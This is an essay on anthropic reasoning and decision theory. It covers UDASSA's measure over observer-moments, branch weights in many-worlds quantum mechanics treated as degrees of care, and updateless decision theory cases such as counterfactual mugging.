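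Suppose running our universe takes 400 bits. The walker's present moment has a 60-bit locator, and someone on a distant planet, having exactly the same experience, has a 70-bit locator. If these are the only programs that count, the two moments have measures 2^−460 and 2^−470. The walker's measure is 2^10, or 1,024, times larger, whatever the length of the universe's program. If she doesn't know which of the two she is, she should be about 99.9% confident that she is the one with the shorter locator. It would take 1,024 people with 70-bit locators to equal her measure.

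Infinite universes are no longer a problem. No complete locator is the beginning of another, so the probabilities of all locators add up to at most 1. The universe's observers therefore share at most the universe's own 2^−400, however many of them there are.

The theory also gives a reason to expect steady laws. A program for Nelson's changing universe has to contain everything in the steady program, plus an instruction to switch, the date, and the new laws. Suppose the instruction and the date take 50 bits. All the possible new laws share the remaining measure, so the universes that switch on that date together have at most 2^−50 times the measure of the steady one, or about one part in 10^15.

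Chance fluctuations are harder to dismiss. If our universe lasts forever after its stars burn out, drifting atoms will occasionally form a brain that has exactly the walker's experience. In an endless future, these "Boltzmann brains" would infinitely outnumber ordinary ones. A locator that gave the exact time and place of such a brain would be extremely long, so Matolcsi at first considered them negligible. But a reader pointed out that a much shorter locator could start with the walker's own 60-bit locator and then specify the first accidental copy of what is there. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the copy has about a millionth of the walker's measure.

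A one-in-a-million probability of being a Boltzmann brain is far better than near certainty, but that figure depends on the reference machine. A machine that searched for accidental copies by default would favour the Boltzmann brain. More observations wouldn't correct this, because some other accidental brain would share each of them.

In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney lists several predictions of the theory. The laws of physics and the initial conditions should fit into a fairly short program, the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for people to exist, and there should not be vastly more aliens than humans. The size prediction follows because finding someone in a bigger universe usually takes a longer locator. This prediction is hard to reconcile with infinite space, which Tegmark regards as the standard picture in cosmology, and with quantum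 theories in which the universe keeps branching.

### People in numbered rooms

Carlsmith sees the appeal of a theory that can handle infinite universes, but thinks it weights people strangely. Imagine a million people with identical experiences, in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. If the shortest locators use the room numbers in binary, the first room needs one digit and the last needs 20. The person in room 1 then has 2^19 (about half a million) times the measure of the person in the last room, ignoring the bits that mark where a number ends. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if a soul thrown into the building were more likely to land in a room with a short number.

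He uses a bet to show how strange this is. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and room 1 has three times the measure of room 2. On each waking she can accept a bet that pays $30 if she is in room 1 and costs $70 if she is in room 2. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5, so she accepts. But she accepts on both wakings, so she is certain to lose $40 overall. A defender could say that the waking in room 2 is less real, but the person who wakes there would find nothing in the room to confirm it.

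Unequal weights would be easy to reject if there were only ever a million rooms. But with infinitely many rooms, the weights can't all be equal, as Dai pointed out about worlds. They could still stay nearly equal for any ordinary number of people and fall only for enormous numbers, but Carlsmith doubts that UDASSA would give such weights, because each extra symbol in a program lowers the weight so much.

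His other complaint is that nobody knows what the theory implies. The shortest locator might depend on room numbers, on people's hats, or on something no one has thought of. Even the idea that the shortest program describes the universe and the observer separately is a guess, since describing them together might take fewer bits.

One of the theory's supposed successes shows how much depends on the locator. Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulated mind. If we split it down the middle, we get two computers, each one atom thick and running the same mind. It is hard to say when one mind became two. On UDASSA we don't have to, because a locator could already pick out either layer of the thick computer. The mind already had twice the measure it would have on a computer one atom thick, and splitting leaves that total unchanged.

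But then shaving off one layer would halve the mind's measure without changing anything in its experience. By this reckoning, removing the layer would be as bad as tossing a coin and ending the simulation on heads. A locator that followed the computation instead of picking out atoms would avoid this result, because thinning the computer would hardly affect it. We can't say whether thickness matters until we know which kind of locator is shorter.

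### Obelisks and printed worlds

If short locators make a moment more real, people can make themselves more real by becoming easier to find. In an early example that Nelson credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone spends resources building a unique arrow that points at herself. Dai replied that such an arrow might be worth having under UDASSA, but that the resources could still do more good elsewhere, and that it was unclear how much measure the arrow would add.

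In 2026 Matolcsi extended the arrow example to what he calls the obelisk race. Suppose a civilisation needs a 60-bit locator because it is one among very many. If it builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe, it can be located as "the planet with the largest golden obelisk", which takes only 40 bits. Everything that happens around the obelisk then has about a million times as much measure as before, so a party there would be worth a million ordinary parties. That could justify an enormous building budget. Other civilisations have the same incentive, and each loses its advantage when someone builds a larger obelisk. Matolcsi thinks they might agree to limit the race but expects them to waste a significant share of their resources on it anyway.

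His other case is "world-summoning by writing". Mathematicians design the rules for a world with unlimited time and resources, and people add complete descriptions of their own brains to the program. They can't run it because their universe has too little of both. The program is also very long, so the world it describes has almost no measure. But the people then print the program and put up copies across many galaxies. Now a much shorter program can produce the ideal world by running their universe, finding the most common text in it, and running that text as a program, which makes the ideal world far more real.

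Tegmark would find this hard to accept. He asks whether running a simulation makes the simulated universe exist "more" when its structure already exists among all the others, and he calls it absurd that a memory stick holding the description could make a difference. Under UDASSA, the memory stick can matter if it makes the description easier to find.

Someone could keep the measure view and blame these results on program length. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, for example, also penalises long running times. Matolcsi doubts this would help, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, and ordinary human lives also come billions of years into a long computation. A measure that didn't depend on obelisks or printed programs would avoid both cases, but its defender would have to explain why they make no difference to how real something is.

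Matolcsi also objects to measures in general. If one side of a room had very little reality fluid, someone walking across the room wouldn't notice. Her only evidence could be that she exists at this moment, which might suggest that the moment has a lot of measure. He doesn't trust even this inference. Suppose her moment has little measure, but her choices affect later moments that have a great deal. Her choices matter, and she may choose badly if she assumes that her own moment must have high measure.

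### A bet across two universes

Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, asks why a true measure should govern our choices, even supposing that there is one and we know it. He imagines only two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment, which comes out "a" in A and "b" in B. Beforehand, you can bet $10 at even odds that the result will be "a", so you would gain $10 in A and lose $10 in B. Weighting by measure gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8, so the standard advice is to take the bet.

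Dai replies that this advice assumes you care about each universe in proportion to its measure. If you care only about what happens in B, you should decline. He thinks you could rationally decline even if B had measure 0. A measure affects your decisions only if you include it in your utility function, and he sees nothing that forces you to.

In the same exchange, Finney argued that the measure is more than a label on a universe, because it determines what you are likely to experience, and you are more likely to experience "a". He compared Dai's bettor to someone in a single universe who cares only about what happens if an unlikely outcome occurs. Such a person may be consistent, but usually ends up badly off.

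Dai answered that in a single universe, evolution would remove people like that. But in his example, the people who care only about B do very well in B, while those who bet on "a" lose there. Each group succeeds in the universe it cares about. Finney accepted part of this symmetry but said that we are more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds, because "that is what measure means".

His answer is good for a bettor who wants pleasant experiences herself, but less convincing for someone who also cares about what happens outside her own life. Dai mentions people who write wills and set up foundations, although they will never see the results. A bettor could agree that she will probably see "a" and still care more about the people in B.

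Dai later gave an example in which the measure of an observer's experience is a poor guide to action even if she cares about outcomes in the usual way. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), a mad scientist has uploaded a prisoner into a computer. The scientist throws a ten-sided die and will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner correctly guesses whether it landed on 0. There are 91 copies of the prisoner if the die landed on 0, and only one otherwise.

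If every copy has equal measure, 0 accounts for 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 units and the other nine numbers together for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the prisoner should be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. But the copies all reason alike and give the same answer. Guessing "0" gets the family support in one case out of ten, and guessing "not 0" does so in nine out of ten, so the prisoner should guess "not 0".

A reader replied in *udt2 and against ud assa* that exact copies don't necessarily add measure on UDASSA, but allowed that a version in which they do is conceivable. Finney says they do add measure. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai concludes that the weights for a decision should attach to the outcomes it affects, not to the moment in which the agent makes it. A defender of the measure view can accept this and say that outcomes have an objective measure too. The prisoner's case therefore counts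 against the self-selection rule as a guide to action, but not against the measure view as a whole.

The defender's best remaining argument is that a measure explains why we see order. Dai told Nelson that he regards himself as living in all three universes, and acts as if he lived only in the steady one because he cares very little about the other two. This explains Dai's behavior, but not why the laws of physics didn't change on 1 November. Dai wasn't sure that anything needed explaining. If everything exists, people in orderly worlds exist, and they have no more reason to be surprised than someone who has won a lottery. Nelson replied that someone who won the lottery every day would look for an explanation, and our world has stayed orderly every day for as long as anyone remembers.

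### What could fix the measure?

If the measure is real, something ought to determine it. Finney suggests picturing infinitely many universal machines that run all possible programs, where an object's measure is the fraction of machines that print it. Dai mentions a similar idea associated with Schmidhuber, in which a "Great Programmer" uses an algorithm called FAST to run every program on a computer. Each world's share of the computing time would then determine its measure, and the Speed Prior would be correct. But we would still need to know why such a computer exists.

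The choice of reference machine now becomes a question about reality, which Finney saw as a serious problem. One machine may give more measure to a coin landing heads and another to its landing tails, and these measures can't both be correct for predicting what we should expect. He concluded that one particular machine probably creates the multiverse, and hoped it would someday become obvious which machine was the "unit UTM", or basic universal Turing machine. Müller tried to derive such a machine from how easily machines emulate one another, but failed, and Dai wrote that we don't even know what a justification for choosing one would look like.

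Experience can give an observer evidence about which machine is the true one. Suppose one candidate gives most measure to worlds with Bigfoot behind a certain door, and another to worlds with an empty room. What she finds behind the door would favour one of them, but to say by how much, she needs to have started with some weight on each machine. If she can compute those weights, using them to average the machines' priors gives another universal prior, with its own reference machine. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing a machine, which is the problem she was trying to solve.

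Dai adds that the true measure might not come from a computer, because most of mathematics lies beyond what any program can compute. Tegmark considers the possibility that reality contains only structures whose relations a program can compute in finitely many steps. If so, this would remove Dai's worry about the rest of mathematics, but it wouldn't determine how much measure each computable structure has.

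A defender can accept the machine as a brute fact, much as many physicists accept the basic laws. That would be awkward for Tegmark, who treated all structures as equally real to avoid having to explain why some equations hold and others don't. If one machine determines how real each structure is, he has to explain why it is that machine.

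## What does it mean to care about every branch of a quantum measurement?

The measure view needs a number for how real each world is, and nobody has found a source of such numbers that covers all possible worlds. Quantum mechanics supplies numbers for a much smaller collection. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, and each branch has a weight. Some philosophers treat these weights as probabilities, while Hilary Greaves treats them as degrees of care.

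### Two problems of probability

Suppose Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle, and the result can be "up" or "down". The particle's quantum state gives each result a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the result's weight. In textbook quantum mechanics, the state collapses to a single result when Alice measures the spin. The Born rule says that each result's probability equals its weight. If "up" has weight 0.9, she should expect it about 900 times in 1,000 measurements of particles in this state. Experiments have confirmed the rule's predictions many times, in some cases to 13 decimal places, as Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds*.

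Everett left out the collapse. The measuring device and Alice are also made of particles, so the equation that describes the particle applies to them too. After the measurement, the combined state has one part in which the device reads "up" and Alice sees "up", and another in which the device reads "down" and Alice sees "down". A process called decoherence stops the two parts from noticeably affecting each other, and each then counts as a branch.

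Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, distinguishes two problems. The incoherence problem is whether probability makes any sense when Alice knows that both results will occur, since it is unclear what could have a probability of 0.9. The quantitative problem is why the probabilities should equal the weights. With one branch for each result, a probability of 1/2 each might seem more natural. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, argues that recent accounts solve neither problem.

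Greaves sees two problems for a believer in many worlds who gives up on probability altogether. The believer would not know how to act, since every option has good results in some branches and bad ones in others. She would also have little reason to believe the theory, because a theory on which every sequence of results occurs somewhere seems compatible with whatever she observes. Greaves thinks one principle could solve both problems. The principle is that a rational person cares about her successors, the later versions of herself in different branches, in proportion to the weights of their branches.

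### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to prove that a rational believer in many worlds must bet as if the Born rule were true. The philosopher David Wallace later reconstructed and extended the proof. It concerns games in which a player receives a prize that depends on the result of measuring a quantum state. The player's preferences must satisfy axioms much like Savage's and two further conditions. Physicality requires her to be indifferent between two descriptions of the same physical situation. Measurement neutrality requires her to be indifferent between two games with the same initial state, measured quantity and prizes, however the measurements are carried out.

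If "up" and "down" have equal weights, a symmetry argument shows that the game is worth the average of its two prizes, so each result has a decision weight of 1/2. If there are ten results of equal weight, each has a decision weight of 1/10.

Suppose that "up" has weight 0.9 and "down" has 0.1. Alice can measure the spin indirectly by linking the particle to a second system with ten possible readings. She arranges the link so that nine readings go with "up", one goes with "down", and all ten have weight 0.1. Each reading then gets a decision weight of 1/10, so "up" gets 9/10. By measurement neutrality, "up" must also get 9/10 if she measures the spin directly. Deutsch and Wallace extend the argument to weights that cannot be written as fractions.

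The Deutsch-Wallace result is stronger than Savage's, which allows rational people with the same evidence to disagree about probabilities. If the proof works, rational players can disagree about how much they like the prizes but not about the decision weights of the measurement results.

### Care in place of uncertainty

Savage designed his theory for people who don't know what will happen, so it is unclear whether it applies to Alice, who does. The philosopher Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that she should still feel uncertain. When she splits, she could expect to experience nothing, both results together, or one of them without knowing which. Having two successors can hardly amount to dying, and no successor will see both results, so he concluded that she should expect to experience only one result.

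Greaves replies that Alice will become the successor who sees "up" and also the one who sees "down". She should confidently expect each experience, though not the two combined. She can be uncertain only if there is a fact she doesn't know, and there is no further fact about which successor is really her. Similarly, if an electron has no exact location, it is a mistake to wonder where exactly it is. This reply assumes that being the same person over time is just a matter of physical and mental connections, an assumption Saunders and Wallace also accept.

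Greaves therefore drops the uncertainty and keeps the decision theory. She follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is having future selves who are suitably connected to one's present self. Alice has this connection to both successors, so she has the usual reason to care about each. In Savage's terms, the states are now branches, and an act assigns a prize to each branch. The numbers he called probabilities now measure how much Alice cares about each branch.

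Suppose Alice can accept a bet in which she gains 10 units of utility if the result is "up" and loses 50 if it is "down". With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so she should accept it on either reading. If only one result will occur, she has a 90% chance of winning, and if she wins, nobody has lost anything. On Greaves's reading, she is certain that one successor will gain 10 and another will lose 50, and she accepts because she cares nine times as much about the first. On both readings she would be indifferent if the possible loss were 90, so her bets don't show which reading she holds.

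Greaves argues that accepting and declining are two different games, each with its own set of branches, and that only the game Alice chooses takes place. This answers the objection that if everything happens, Alice will both accept and decline.

### Why the axiom becomes doubtful

If there is only one result, Alice has little reason to care which method the device uses, as long as it works. If all her successors are real, the method seems to matter more, because the direct measurement appears to produce two successors and the indirect measurement ten.

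Greaves imagines an Egalitarian, who cares equally about every successor. For the indirect measurement, the Egalitarian agrees that "up" should count for 9/10, because nine of her ten successors see it. For the direct measurement, she gives each result a weight of 1/2, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20. She therefore accepts the bet with one device and declines it with the other. This violates measurement neutrality, but she can give a reason for it. Calling her irrational because both devices measure the same spin would beg the question, since she denies that only the spin being measured matters.

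Greaves rejects Egalitarianism for a different reason. Branches can't be counted, because decoherence defines them only approximately and no fact settles how finely to divide the state. A slightly different division can change the number of branches enormously while hardly changing the total weight of "up". Branching also often depends on position, which varies continuously. So the Egalitarian has no definite number of successors to treat equally.

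However, the branches themselves may depend on the weights. We treat two branches as separate because the interference between them is negligible, but calling it negligible may already require assuming that parts of the state with tiny weights don't matter. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, discusses a similar worry from the physicist Wojciech Zurek. If the Born rule helps to define the branches, we can't fully derive the rule from an argument about the people in them.

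### The Born rule as a starting point

The failure of Egalitarianism doesn't prove measurement neutrality. Greaves thinks measurement neutrality is true, because it follows from the Born rule, but not obvious enough to support the rule. She proposes that we accept the Born rule itself as a more or less primitive principle of rational action. It helps her case that alternatives are hard to find. The ones she considers either depend on arbitrary ways of describing the physics or list preferences case by case.

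Greaves compares this principle with ordinary self-interest. If my future self is just a later person with certain connections to me, someone could ask why I should care about him in particular, and there may be no answer except that creatures who didn't care about their futures tended to die out. Not caring is consistent, but most of us still think it reasonable to look after our own future. People who ignore branch weights will likewise tend to die out in high-weight branches. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't already care more about those branches, and she thinks it doesn't have to.

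The philosopher David Papineau argues that the one-world view needs an unexplained principle too. When we bet, we want to win, and a 90% chance of winning doesn't guarantee that we will. Philosophers haven't agreed on why we should bet according to the chances anyway.

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, denies that the two cases are alike. He compares a probability to a mark on a map that shows where to find water. Nobody needs a further principle to explain why thirsty people should follow the map, since that is what it is for. Likewise, probabilities are for making decisions when we don't know what will happen. If nothing is uncertain, a believer in many worlds still has to show that probabilities have a similar use.

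Kent objects that once we can postulate rules of rational action, nothing limits us to the Born rule. We could, for example, postulate a rule that gives some branches negative weights. Greaves can answer that her principle is much more natural than that one, but that answer relies on a judgement about naturalness, as does rejecting a reference machine with Bigfoot built in.

### Caring about the whole branching world

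Price's main objection is that many worlds give people something new to have preferences about. In a single world, Alice can care about what happens, though she may not know what that will be. If all the branches are real, she can also care about the pattern they form together. She might want none of her successors in the branches to suffer badly, however much the others gain. Decision theory normally lets people care about whatever they like, so Price sees no reason to call her irrational.

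The Deutsch-Wallace rule also involves preferences of this kind, because it ranks whole sets of branches by their weighted total utility.

Price illustrates the difference with a swimmer who loses a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy. The operation carries a small risk that he will lose the other leg, which seems worth taking. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. He is now much less happy to agree, even if he is certain he won't be the one without legs. He might feel the same if the copy were in a low-weight branch.

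Choices between branches may therefore resemble choices about fairness within a group. Price imagines a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal option is better for six children and worse for none, but many people would think it unjust. A believer in many worlds could also be happy to buy lottery tickets, since a small loss for most of her successors guarantees that one of them becomes rich.

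Greaves replied that the successors in different branches are all the same person's future selves, whereas the seven children are not. We usually accept that a person may trade a loss for one possible future self against a gain for another. Price answered that decision theory concerns what the agent values when she chooses, and those things don't have to happen to her. The parent could be placing a quantum bet for the children, who would then have successors in every branch. Greaves's reply explains why we might allow trade-offs among our own successors, but it doesn't show that rationality requires them.

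### More of a successor

Price also asks why a branch's low weight should reduce our concern for the people in it. When only one outcome occurs, we largely ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist, but a victim in a low-weight branch does exist and feels real pain.

The physicist Lev Vaidman calls a branch's squared amplitude its "measure of existence". Greaves interprets this measure more cautiously than the similar-sounding "reality fluid". She thinks that a successor is either real or not, so the one who sees "up" is no more real than the one who sees "down", though there is more of her. Alice cares more about the "up" successor because more of her future is in that branch.

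Price doubts that this helps, because he doesn't see why concern for someone should depend on how much of them there is. The philosopher David Albert made a similar objection with a deliberately silly rule, under which Alice cares most about the successors with the heaviest bodies because, in a sense, there is more of them. He thinks the size of a branch is no better a reason to care more about a successor.

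A defender can point out that body weight changes after the measurement. Suppose two branches have equal squared amplitudes, and the successor in one of them doubles in body weight over the following year. Albert's rule gives the two branches 1/2 each at first but 1/3 and 2/3 a year later, so Alice's bets would depend on when they paid out. Squared amplitudes avoid this problem because when a branch splits again, the squared amplitudes of its parts add up to that of the original branch. This makes them better suited to planning, but it doesn't explain why someone in a branch with a smaller squared amplitude should matter less.

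### Other rules and other weights

Kent describes several other rules that a believer in many worlds could follow. If Alice declines the earlier bet, all her successors stay at 0. Here is what she would do under four of the rules:

| What Alice cares about | Value of the bet | Does she accept? |
|---|---|---|
| the weighted average | 4 | yes |
| her worst-off successor | −50 | no |
| her best-off successor | 10 | yes |
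| the middle successor, by weight | 10 | yes |

Wallace argues that such alternatives conflict with consistent planning. Suppose Alice follows the last rule and can play a game that pays 10 in branches with weight 0.9 and kills her in the rest. She accepts, because the middle successor survives. But if she plays seven times, survivors have a total weight of 0.9^7, or about 0.48, so the middle successor is dead. She would therefore accept each game if offered them one at a time, but refuse all seven if offered them together.

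Kent accepts that such conflicts can occur, but argues that the rule's recommendations are clear once Alice has fixed the period it covers. He adds that perfectly consistent planning is too much to demand, since real people's values change over time. The reply is weaker when the games come one after another and Alice's values stay the same.

He also defends a way for Alice to count successors without counting branches, which is to count the different memories they will have. Suppose an experiment has three outcomes, and only the first leads to a second experiment, which has two outcomes. After the first experiment she has three kinds of successor, and equal care gives them 1/3 each. After the second she has four kinds, and equal care gives them 1/4 each. The share of her care that goes to successors who saw the first outcome has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

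To remove this conflict, Kent suggests weighting the successors by the order of events they remember. The two who remember both experiments get 1/6 each, and the other two get 1/3 each. These weights sum to 1 and stay consistent as the experiments proceed, but they do not depend on the squared amplitudes. Even if the first outcome had a squared amplitude of 0.98, the successors who saw it would receive only 1/3 of her care.

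One objection is that stray cosmic rays and other quantum events constantly make small changes in Alice's brain, so her successors' mental states may be as hard to count as branches. Kent replies that the case against counting then depends on a vague theory of the mind, which is an awkward way to defend a theory of fundamental physics. His proposal is coherent, but it also has the odd feature that how much Alice cares about each successor depends on when she looks at the results. If she looked only after both experiments had finished, she would remember a single event with four outcomes, and each successor would get a weight of 1/4.

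### Can experiments confirm the theory?

Even if Alice should care about branches in proportion to their weights, she needs a reason to believe the theory that contains those weights. Greaves argues that care can play the same role as chance in giving her that reason. According to a standard argument for Bayes' rule, someone who updates in any other way will accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If Alice's betting odds come from care, updating in another way would lead her to accept bets that together lose money in every branch, so she too should follow Bayes' rule.

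Suppose she has equal confidence in two many-worlds theories, one of which gives "up" a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.5. She makes ten measurements and sees "up" nine times. The weight of her particular sequence is 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039, on the first theory and 0.5^10, or about 0.001, on the second. Bayes' rule then favours the first theory by about 40 to 1. Greaves doesn't claim that her argument is conclusive. It contains no objection, for instance, to someone who treats all the results as irrelevant and never changes her mind.

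Kent thinks the argument confuses two kinds of weight. He imagines a universe that splits in two whenever someone presses a button, with a 0 appearing on a tape in one copy and a 1 in the other. The copies have no weights, but the inhabitants believe they do and try to learn them by a method that Greaves developed with Wayne Myrvold. After many presses, those who have seen 70% zeros conclude that 0 has weight 0.7, and those who have seen 20% conclude that it has weight 0.2. By its own estimate, each group belongs to the branches that matter, but every estimate is wrong because there are no weights to learn.

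In another example, the beings who simulate the universe make all experiences three times as intense in copies where a 0 appears. This is a reason to care three times as much about what happens there, which gives caring weights of 3/4 and 1/4. After 100 presses, the copies with 65 to 85 zeros have about 98% of the total caring weight but make up only about 0.2% of all copies, so nearly everyone infers the wrong weights. Kent concludes that a reason to care more about a branch needn't be a reason to expect to be in it.

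The example relies on counting copies, which is possible in his universe but not among quantum branches. A defender of Greaves can therefore say that only the squared amplitudes are available to play both roles. But this wouldn't explain why they play the second role. Albert makes the related point that a reason to act as though the world were a certain way doesn't show that it is.

Some philosophers try to fill this gap with uncertainty that arises after the branching. Before Alice's successors look at the device, each can wonder which branch she is in. In Vaidman's version, Alice takes a sleeping pill and wakes up in one of two similar rooms, depending on the result. Paul Tappenden defends uncertainty of this kind in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse* (2011). This uncertainty answers the incoherence problem, because 0.9 can be a successor's credence that she is in the "up"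 branch.

Greaves agrees that the successors are uncertain, and that Alice could plan on their behalf by adopting the bets they would want. But Greaves thinks Alice bets as she does because she cares more about the "up" successor, not because both successors will briefly be unsure which branch they are in. Their uncertainty also doesn't explain why a successor's credence should be 0.9 and not 1/2.

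Adlam and Barandes deny that self-location can produce the Born rule. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction of red marbles is 43%, but nothing has a 43% probability until someone picks a marble, and the probability then depends on how they pick. In the many-worlds interpretation nothing picks a branch, so they think the branch weights are not probabilities.

They also argue that the rule can't be obtained any other way. It can't be one of the theory's physical axioms, because it applies to branches, and branches emerge from the more basic physics. Similarly, we couldn't derive tables and chairs from chemistry and then add an axiom that they are yellow. The rule can't follow from axioms that don't mention probability. And we can't infer it from past experiments, because induction relies on nature being fairly uniform, while almost any pattern of results occurs in some branch.

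This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the weights to explain what we observe. It seems less damaging to Greaves's rule for action, which doesn't need a process that picks one branch because Alice cares about all of them. Adlam and Barandes would reply that a principle from outside physics also needs justification, and Greaves admits that her principle is only partly justified. She too leaves open whether care can support confirmation.

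### A weight that physics supplies

Greaves takes her numbers from existing quantum physics. If an electron can reach a point on a screen by two routes, physicists add the routes' amplitudes and then square the result. If the amplitudes are opposite, they cancel and the electron never arrives there. Physicists would need the amplitudes to predict this even if nobody used them to make decisions.

Kent warns that a number attached to a branch need not give anyone a reason for anything. In one of his imaginary universes, the simulators write a number in an inaccessible part of each copy's sky, and the inhabitants have no reason to care about it. There is more reason to care about amplitudes, because they affect what happens in experiments. But interference between branches large enough to contain people is normally negligible, so Alice's successors would not notice the weights of their own branches.

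Someone who wanted to care about all possible worlds in the same way could not even start from the Born rule's weights. Worlds with different laws are not parts of one quantum state, and no known equation gives them amplitudes or lets them interfere. Greaves can accept the Born rule as a starting point partly because the physics already contains the weights and there are few sensible alternatives. For all possible worlds, each choice of reference machine gives an alternative set of weights.

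## Could the weights on all possible worlds be degrees of care?

Someone who cares about all possible worlds has no weights from physics, and she also needs a reason to keep caring about worlds that her evidence has ruled out. Updateless decision theory offers one. Agents who follow it choose the policy that is best according to the prior and never re-weight the worlds in light of evidence. In the theory's standard example, agents who stop caring about the excluded worlds do worse on average.

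### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the case. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the walker for $100. On heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega has just explained all this to her, and she must decide whether to pay.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. She could not have promised in advance, because she hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again. The coin also lands tails in nearly every quantum branch, so she can't justify paying as a way to benefit successors who saw heads, and the $10,000 exists only in a possible world that isn't hers.

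A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 under the prior weights, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she first updates on the coin having landed tails, tails has weight 1, so paying is worth −$100 and she should refuse. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents refuse if they follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, or evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act is evidence for. Agents who follow updateless decision theory pay.

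The two methods gave the same answer about the umbrella because what the walker did on hearing "dry" had no effect in the worlds where she heard "rain". Here, what she does on tails determines what she receives on heads, because Omega predicts that choice.

One argument for paying is that a rule of refusing is unstable. An agent that expected to meet Omega tomorrow and could rewrite its decision rule today would choose a rule of paying. The walker can reply that she had no such chance and that the toss has already happened.

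A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* replied differently by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the walker gives equal prior weight to meeting each, refusing is worth more, since it earns $10,000 from No-mega while paying earns an average of $4,950 from Omega. To justify paying, she must give Omega slightly more than twice the weight of No-mega. The updateless recommendation therefore depends on these prior weights, which no later evidence changes.

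### Updating as ceasing to care

When the walker updates, she sets the weights of excluded worlds to zero and scales up the rest. The scaling never changes which act is better, so only the zeros can affect her choice. Suppose an updateless walker keeps her weights of one half but doesn't care at all about what happens in heads worlds. Paying is then worth −$50 to her and refusing $0, so she refuses, just as she would after updating. She may refuse because she believes that the heads world isn't real, or because she has stopped caring about it.

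There are also positions in between. If she cares about heads worlds k times as much as about tails worlds, she should pay when k × 10,000 is more than 100, that is, when k is above 0.01. Dai imagined lowering the prize to $101. A fully updateless agent would still pay, but the walker would pay only if k were above 0.99. He thought that a person's concern for others might stay fixed while her concern for herself shifted with her observations. In a 2024 comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he suggested that updating might be right for people with indexical values, which refer to oneself, here and now.

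The decision theorist Benja Fallenstein described a case that makes this reading of updating look less attractive. Omega wakes you after a long suspension and hands you a button. Pressing it does nothing except hurt you. Omega gives you the button only if either humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or humanity has died out and it predicted that you would not. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time and humanity was as likely to flourish as to die out.

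Humanity has flourished in 99% of the worlds where you hold the button, by weight, if your policy is to press it, but in only 1% if your policy is not to. An agent who updates on holding the button, separately for each policy, will therefore press it, as if that could save humanity. But humanity's chances are one half whatever you do. An agent who follows updateless decision theory correctly doesn't press the button.

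Calling the update a change in care doesn't justify it. Someone who cared only about worlds in which she holds the button would have a reason to press it, but hardly anyone has that preference. Fallenstein concluded that when our choices affect whether we are there to make them, we should not update at all.

### Caring more about simple worlds

In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant combined updateless choice with the caring view. He believes in something like Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures, but denies that any of them exists more than another. He thinks "exists" is useful only when it means "exists in the universe we can see", which is why people can truthfully say that Paris exists and Tolkien's Minas Tirith doesn't. He cares more about worlds with simple laws.

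He presents this as a conversation about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Suppose a certain starting pattern eventually produces a civilisation, and one of its members is planning a doomsday device. Scientists have been simulating it all but cancel the project before learning whether the civilisation survives. One speaker still hopes that it does. The rule and the starting pattern determine what happens, whether or not anyone runs the program. When this speaker hears that the rule actually takes millions of bits to describe, he still hopes the civilisation survives, but much less strongly. He calls this a personal preference for interesting worlds that arise from simple beginnings.

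Garrabrant's agent chooses the policy p that maximises

the sum, over all worlds w, of 2^−K(w) × U(p, w),

where K(w) is the length of the shortest description of w, and U(p, w) is how good things are in w if the agent follows p. An agent who thinks that one world is real, and uses a simplicity prior to guess which, would maximise the same sum. She would call 2^−K(w) her credence in w, while he calls it his degree of care.

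Suppose purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky in some worlds, and describing such a world takes 40 bits more than describing an ordinary one. Garrabrant then cares roughly 10^12 times less about the pumpkin world. If wearing a helmet reduces his comfort by one unit in the ordinary world and prevents a loss of 1,000 units in the pumpkin world, its weighted benefit is about a billionth of a unit. He therefore doesn't wear it, and neither would someone who believed the simplicity prior.

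Learning from experience works in the same way. Observed frequencies still matter on the caring view, though a commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* wondered whether it makes them meaningless. Suppose the walker cares equally about worlds where a coin has two heads and worlds where it is fair. Ten heads in a row come up in all of the two-headed worlds but in only 1/1,024 of the fair ones, by weight. Her policy for what to do after ten heads therefore matters 1,024 times as much in the two-headed worlds, and the best policy is to bet heavily on another head.

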